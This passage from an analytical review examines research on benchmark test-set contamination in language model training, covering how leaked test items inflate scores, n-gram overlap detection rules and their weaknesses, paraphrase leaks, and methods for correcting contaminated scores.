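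They also fitted a curve to the losses of the clean models and extrapolated it to unlimited computation, which gave a limit of 3.594. Almost every contaminated model had a lower loss than that, even with one copy of the test data, so they say a single copy can be worth more than infinite computation. It's better not to take this literally, because the limit comes from only five small models. A loss of 3.594 still gives the correct token a typical probability below 3%, and larger clean models could surely improve on that.

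Here too, training on more fresh text diluted the effect of contamination, lowering the test loss of clean models and raising it for heavily contaminated ones. Extra training began to raise the loss at 32 copies of the test data in the 34-million-parameter model and at one copy in the 93-million-parameter model. Schaeffer and colleagues took this to mean that larger models lose the advantage of contamination more readily, but larger models may have gained more from each copy and so had more to lose.

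MATH scores stayed flat with only a few copies of the test data, while a single copy raised scores on SQuAD and CNN/Daily Mail, where the model also writes its answers. These results are compatible because F1 and ROUGE give credit for partly correct output, so one copy can raise them slightly, whereas a MATH solution counts only if the final answer is right.

### Test data as a large part of the training mix

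Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) tested the most extreme amounts of contamination. In *Gaperon*, they built French-English models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters and openly mixed benchmark test sets into the last phase of training to see how much it would help. For the 8-billion-parameter model, they tried shares of up to 75%, which meant training on the test data several hundred times.

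The gains were smaller than one might expect. Test data had to make up 16% of the training mix for the model to match the average score of Qwen-2-7B, an Alibaba model of similar size, and the model never reached perfect accuracy. Godey and colleagues suggested that the rest of the mix kept it from memorizing the tests completely. Larger models gained much more. Training on test sets raised the average score by 0.4 points for the smallest model, 3 for the middle one and 15 for the largest, though the averages cover different benchmarks.

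The harm to general ability was moderate. As the share of test data rose to 50%, another model rated the 8-billion-parameter model's stories about half a point lower for coherence, style and originality, and almost the same for grammar. Scores on benchmarks outside the leaked set mostly held steady or improved, by as much as 17 points on a set of healthcare questions, so the training also gave the model useful practice.

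Above 75%, the model became so dependent on the exact wording of the leaked items that a slight mismatch in the test's format led to extremely low scores. Too much repetition can therefore lower a benchmark score, but this effect required far more repetition than the 20 copies at which Jiang and colleagues saw scores fall.

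## Removing and sorting by n-gram overlap

In all these experiments, the researchers knew what had leaked because they had added the test data themselves. Developers, by contrast, have to search their training data for test items, and most look for sequences of words that appear in both. Jiang and colleagues examined three rules for deciding how much overlap counts as contamination.

The simplest rule flags a test item if it shares at least one n-gram with the training data. Google's rule for PaLM flags an item if at least 70% of its 8-grams occur in the training data. Under Meta's rule for Llama 2, a token is contaminated if it lies in a run of more than 10 tokens that matches the training data, and an item's score is the percentage of its tokens that are contaminated.

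Take an invented test sentence of 20 words: "The museum opened in 1912 after a local merchant gave the town his collection of clocks, coins and old maps." Suppose a training document contains the sentence "The museum opened in 1912 after a local merchant gave the town a disused warehouse." The first 12 words match. If each word is one token, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
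|---|---|---|
| Any shared n-gram | the longest shared run is 12 words | flagged for *n* up to 12, clean for *n* = 13 |
| PaLM | 5 of the 13 8-grams match (38%) | clean |
| Llama 2 | 12 of the 20 tokens lie in a long match (60%) | depends on the threshold |

A model trained on that document could use it to answer a question about when the museum opened, but not one about what the merchant collected. None of the three rules distinguishes between these cases.

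### How the settings change the result

Jiang and colleagues took the n-gram overlap rules that Google and Meta apply to test items and applied them to training documents. They flagged a whole document if a single sentence in it overlapped enough with the test set.

The results depended heavily on the settings. For SQuAD, the Llama 2 rule with *n* = 6 flagged 76% of the training documents at a threshold of 70%, and 43% at a threshold of 80%. PaLM's rule flagged fewer than one document in a thousand, even with *n* lowered to 4 and the threshold to 50%. On SST-2, many sentences have fewer than eight words, so an 8-gram rule can't match them.

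Some of the published counts are hard to reconcile with the definitions. On CNN/Daily Mail, the Llama 2 rule with *n* = 14 flagged 14.7% of documents. Each of those documents should share a run of about 14 tokens, usually 10 words or more, with the test set. Yet the simplest rule flagged only 3.5% of documents at *n* = 9 and 1.3% at *n* = 10. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Ding et al., 2024), Meta's original rule tolerates up to four mismatched positions in a run. Jiang and colleagues may have kept that allowance without mentioning it.

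### Cutting flagged documents

Jiang and colleagues then deleted the flagged documents and pretrained GPT-2-small on what was left. They used the simplest rule and the Llama 2 rule, but left out PaLM's because it flagged so little. Depending on the settings, they removed between about 3% and more than 30% of the tokens. Scores showed no consistent change, and some models trained with over 30% of the corpus removed did about as well as the original. Jiang and colleagues concluded that many of the flagged documents weren't contaminated.

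This is fairly convincing evidence of false alarms. The smaller corpus shouldn't have hurt the models much, since a 30% cut still leaves about 19 tokens per parameter, which is close to compute-optimal.

However, the experiment can't show that the rules miss real leaks, because Jiang and colleagues ran it on a corpus with no test items inserted. If that corpus contained few usable test items, even a perfect filter would have left the scores unchanged. On MMLU the original model was already at chance, so filtering could not have lowered its score. A better test would have been to insert the test items, run the filter and then retrain the model.

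### Sorting the test items

For the sorting experiment, Jiang and colleagues followed Meta in grouping test items by their percentage of contaminated tokens. "Clean" items fall below a lower threshold and "dirty" items above an upper one. "Not clean" covers all items except the clean ones, and "not dirty" all except the dirty ones. The table gives the difference between the ground-truth and original models' scores in each group.

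| Group | CNN/Daily Mail: items | Gain in UniEval overall | SQuAD: items | Gain in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 704 | 0.075 | 571 | 0.83 |
| Not clean | 10,786 | 0.107 | 9,999 | 1.78 |
| Not dirty | 9,203 | 0.105 | 9,741 | 1.78 |
| Dirty | 2,287 | 0.102 | 856 | 0.97 |

(The dirty and not-dirty groups for SQuAD add up to 27 more questions than the benchmark has.)

These groups overlap, which makes the rows look more alike than they should. Most items are neither clean nor dirty, so they count in both of the middle rows. The averages imply that those items alone gained about 0.108 on CNN/Daily Mail and 1.85 on SQuAD. The SQuAD questions in the middle gained about twice as much as those at either end, though this could be chance because there are so few questions at the ends. Either way, the gain didn't rise steadily with overlap.

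Jiang and colleagues used the result to challenge the developers' reports. On SQuAD, the contaminated model scored 9.92 on clean items and 10.21 on dirty ones. The leak had raised the score, but a developer who saw only those two numbers might conclude that contamination had made no difference.

This argument has a problem. The group sizes and overlap percentages are identical for the original and the contaminated model. If Jiang and colleagues had searched the contaminated corpus, they would have found every test item in full, and no clean group would have remained. They apparently sorted the items by their overlap with the corpus before they inserted the test data. If so, the "clean" items had leaked just like the rest, which would explain why scores on them rose too.

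The experiment shows that similar scores across groups don't prove a model is immune to contamination if the overlap search has missed the leak. The search could miss it if a developer checks only part of the data, or if someone has reworded the test items. But the experiment doesn't show that n-gram search misses verbatim copies, so Ravaut and colleagues go too far when they cite the study as evidence that Meta's method is ineffective at detecting contaminated items.

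The overlap percentages are also strangely high. Averaged over all items, about 80% of the tokens count as contaminated on both benchmarks, even with *n* set to 15 for CNN/Daily Mail. Either the original corpus already contained most of the test text and the baseline was far from clean, or the matching was looser than the definition suggests.

### Reworded copies

Jiang and colleagues also objected that simple paraphrasing can evade n-gram rules. They did not test this, though later work sometimes credits them with evidence for it. For example, *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites them for the claim that test sets leak through paraphrases and near-duplicates.

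In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), which Jiang and colleagues cite, Yang, Chiang and colleagues had a language model reword test items, and try again whenever an overlap search could still match the new version to the original. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 on the reworded items. The 13-billion-parameter model's score rose from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU, and from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems.

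In detection tests by Yang, Chiang and colleagues, a 10-gram search found none of the reworded items. This result was largely guaranteed, because their procedure rejected any wording that the search could catch. The same search detected verbatim copies of MMLU questions with F1 scores between 0.82 and 1. They did better on the reworded items by looking up the most similar training texts and asking GPT-4 whether each was the same question. This method scored at least 0.94 on both reworded and translated MMLU questions.

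They also used it on real training data, a sample of the large public code collection The Stack. GPT-4 judged that 31 of HumanEval's 164 problems had a reworded counterpart there. Some of these may not be leaks, because programmers often write the same short exercises independently.

The effect of reworded test items in pretraining is less certain. The MMLU models had trained on the reworded test set for 16 passes, which is much more exposure than an occasional paraphrase in a web corpus would give. In the HUBBLE experiments, models pretrained on reworded MMLU questions scored at chance on the originals.

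Liu and Koyejo, who had worked on the 2024 study, also worked with Choquette-Choo and others on *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu et al., 2025). They pretrained GPT-2-type models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token passages that each model could complete word for word from the first 25 tokens. Then they deleted those passages from the corpus and trained new models from scratch.

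When the filter removed only exact 50-token matches, the new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages. When it removed every stretch of text that shared a 5-gram with a passage, they completed about 1%, and more of those were predictable text, such as counting in Roman numerals. The team looked up a random sample of the passages the models still completed and found near-duplicates for all of them. A small *n* therefore catches most natural near-copies, but it also deletes more harmless text.

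Deliberate evasion is much harder to stop. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on copies of a text in which random tokens replaced about half the original ones. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to complete the original word for word. A dishonest developer could train on a test set the same way, without leaving any n-gram overlap to detect.

### Better settings for overlap rules

Overlap rules can work much better than the 2024 experiments suggest, according to *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*. In that study, Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues compared four rules on 13 benchmarks and seven models from the Llama 1 and Pythia families. They judged each rule by the estimated performance gain, which is the model's score on the whole benchmark minus its score on the items that the rule calls clean:

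$$\text{EPG} = S_{\text{all}} - S_{\text{clean}}$$

They reasoned that a good rule flags items on which the model has an advantage, so removing those items should lower its score. For each model and benchmark, they chose the threshold that produced the largest drop relative to its standard error.

The best rule counted only the longest matching run in each item. It found a significant gain in 54 of the 91 combinations of model and benchmark, against 33 to 37 for the other rules. Adding up all the matches, as Meta did for Llama 2, can give an item a high score because of stock phrases from many unrelated documents. Smaller values of *n* also worked better. On PIQA, lowering *n* from 10 to 8 increased the share of items with any match from 34% to 68% and raised the estimated gain. Eight was the smallest value tested, so the best setting could be lower.

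With these settings, the 65-billion-parameter Llama model gained an estimated 18 points on HumanEval and 25 on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Singh and colleagues concluded that developers had underreported the effect of contamination, probably because their rules missed too many contaminated items.

The estimated gain can still be far from the real one. In the 2024 sorting experiment, the contaminated model's overall UniEval score was 0.696 on all the CNN/Daily Mail articles and 0.650 on the clean ones, for an estimated gain of 0.046. The real gain over the original model was 0.105. The original model had an estimated gain of 0.017, even though no test items had been inserted into its training data. The estimate was bound to be unreliable because the articles labeled clean had leaked too, but a developer whose search misses a leak would have the same problem.

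Choosing the threshold that gives the clearest gain is also risky because it may favor settings that flag easy items. Wei and colleagues tested this method on the HUBBLE models, where a twin model trained without the test items provides the correct score. On MMLU, it reduced the typical error from 13.1 points to 2.1 when the leaked items had many copies, but raised it from 1.8 to 7.4 when they had only one. The test used the model's token probabilities instead of n-gram overlap, so it is weak evidence about the longest-match rule.

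Developers haven't settled on a single rule for overlap. Ravaut and colleagues list matching runs of 50 characters for GPT-4 and 8 tokens for Llama 3. For Llama 3, Meta also varied the threshold to find the largest estimated gain, much as Singh and colleagues later recommended. For its Qwen2.5-Coder models, Alibaba instead removed all training items that shared a 10-word run with a test set. In November 2026, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* was still calling for decontamination reports to become routine.

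### Correcting scores without an overlap search

The main proposal of Wei and colleagues is that developers should deliberately leak a few test items and record which ones. These items can then calibrate a detector that looks at how much probability the model gives to the text of an item and estimates the chance $p_i$ that the item leaked. If $y_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the simplest corrected score is

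$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{\sum_i (1 - p_i)\, y_i}{\sum_i (1 - p_i)}$$

So an item that has probably leaked counts for little. About 10 inserted items were enough to calibrate the detector. In simulated MMLU tests where 30% of the items had leaked in many copies, this correction cut the typical error from 13.1 points to 6.4. A version that also uses a second language model to predict how the first would have done without the leak cut the error to 1.8 points.

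The detector was barely better than chance on items with a single copy, and the correction made almost no difference for them. The correction also works less well if the leaked items are unusually hard, because the remaining items then make the test look too easy. All the simulated leaks were exact copies, so the method's performance on paraphrases is unknown.

Outsiders usually can't search a model's training data or add to it, but they can compare the model's scores on original and reworded test items. Xiao and Cheng (2026) did this for 47 public models on four benchmarks in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*. They first checked the method on models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated by fine-tuning. It detected leaks of the original wording but missed models trained on the reworded items, which a second comparison using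 newly written questions identified.

The public models' rankings on the original and reworded questions were nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. This supports comparisons between those models, which are mostly from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 generation. Their scores could still be inflated, because a leak that helps every model equally leaves the ranking unchanged.

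Leakage is much less even in some newer models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* counts an item as leaked only if a base model writes out the complete question and its reference answer without having seen them in the prompt. By this standard, 96% of HumanEval and 80% of GSM8K had leaked into ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, compared with 9% and 0.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models.

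Marking all those items wrong is a harsh correction, since the model might have solved many of them anyway. On GSM8K, it lowers ERNIE's score from 91% to 17%. Only about 20% of the questions had no detected leak, so ERNIE must have answered about 86% of those correctly. Dropping the leaked questions instead would lower its score by only about 5 points. That may be too lenient, because a model can have trained on a question without reproducing it word for word.
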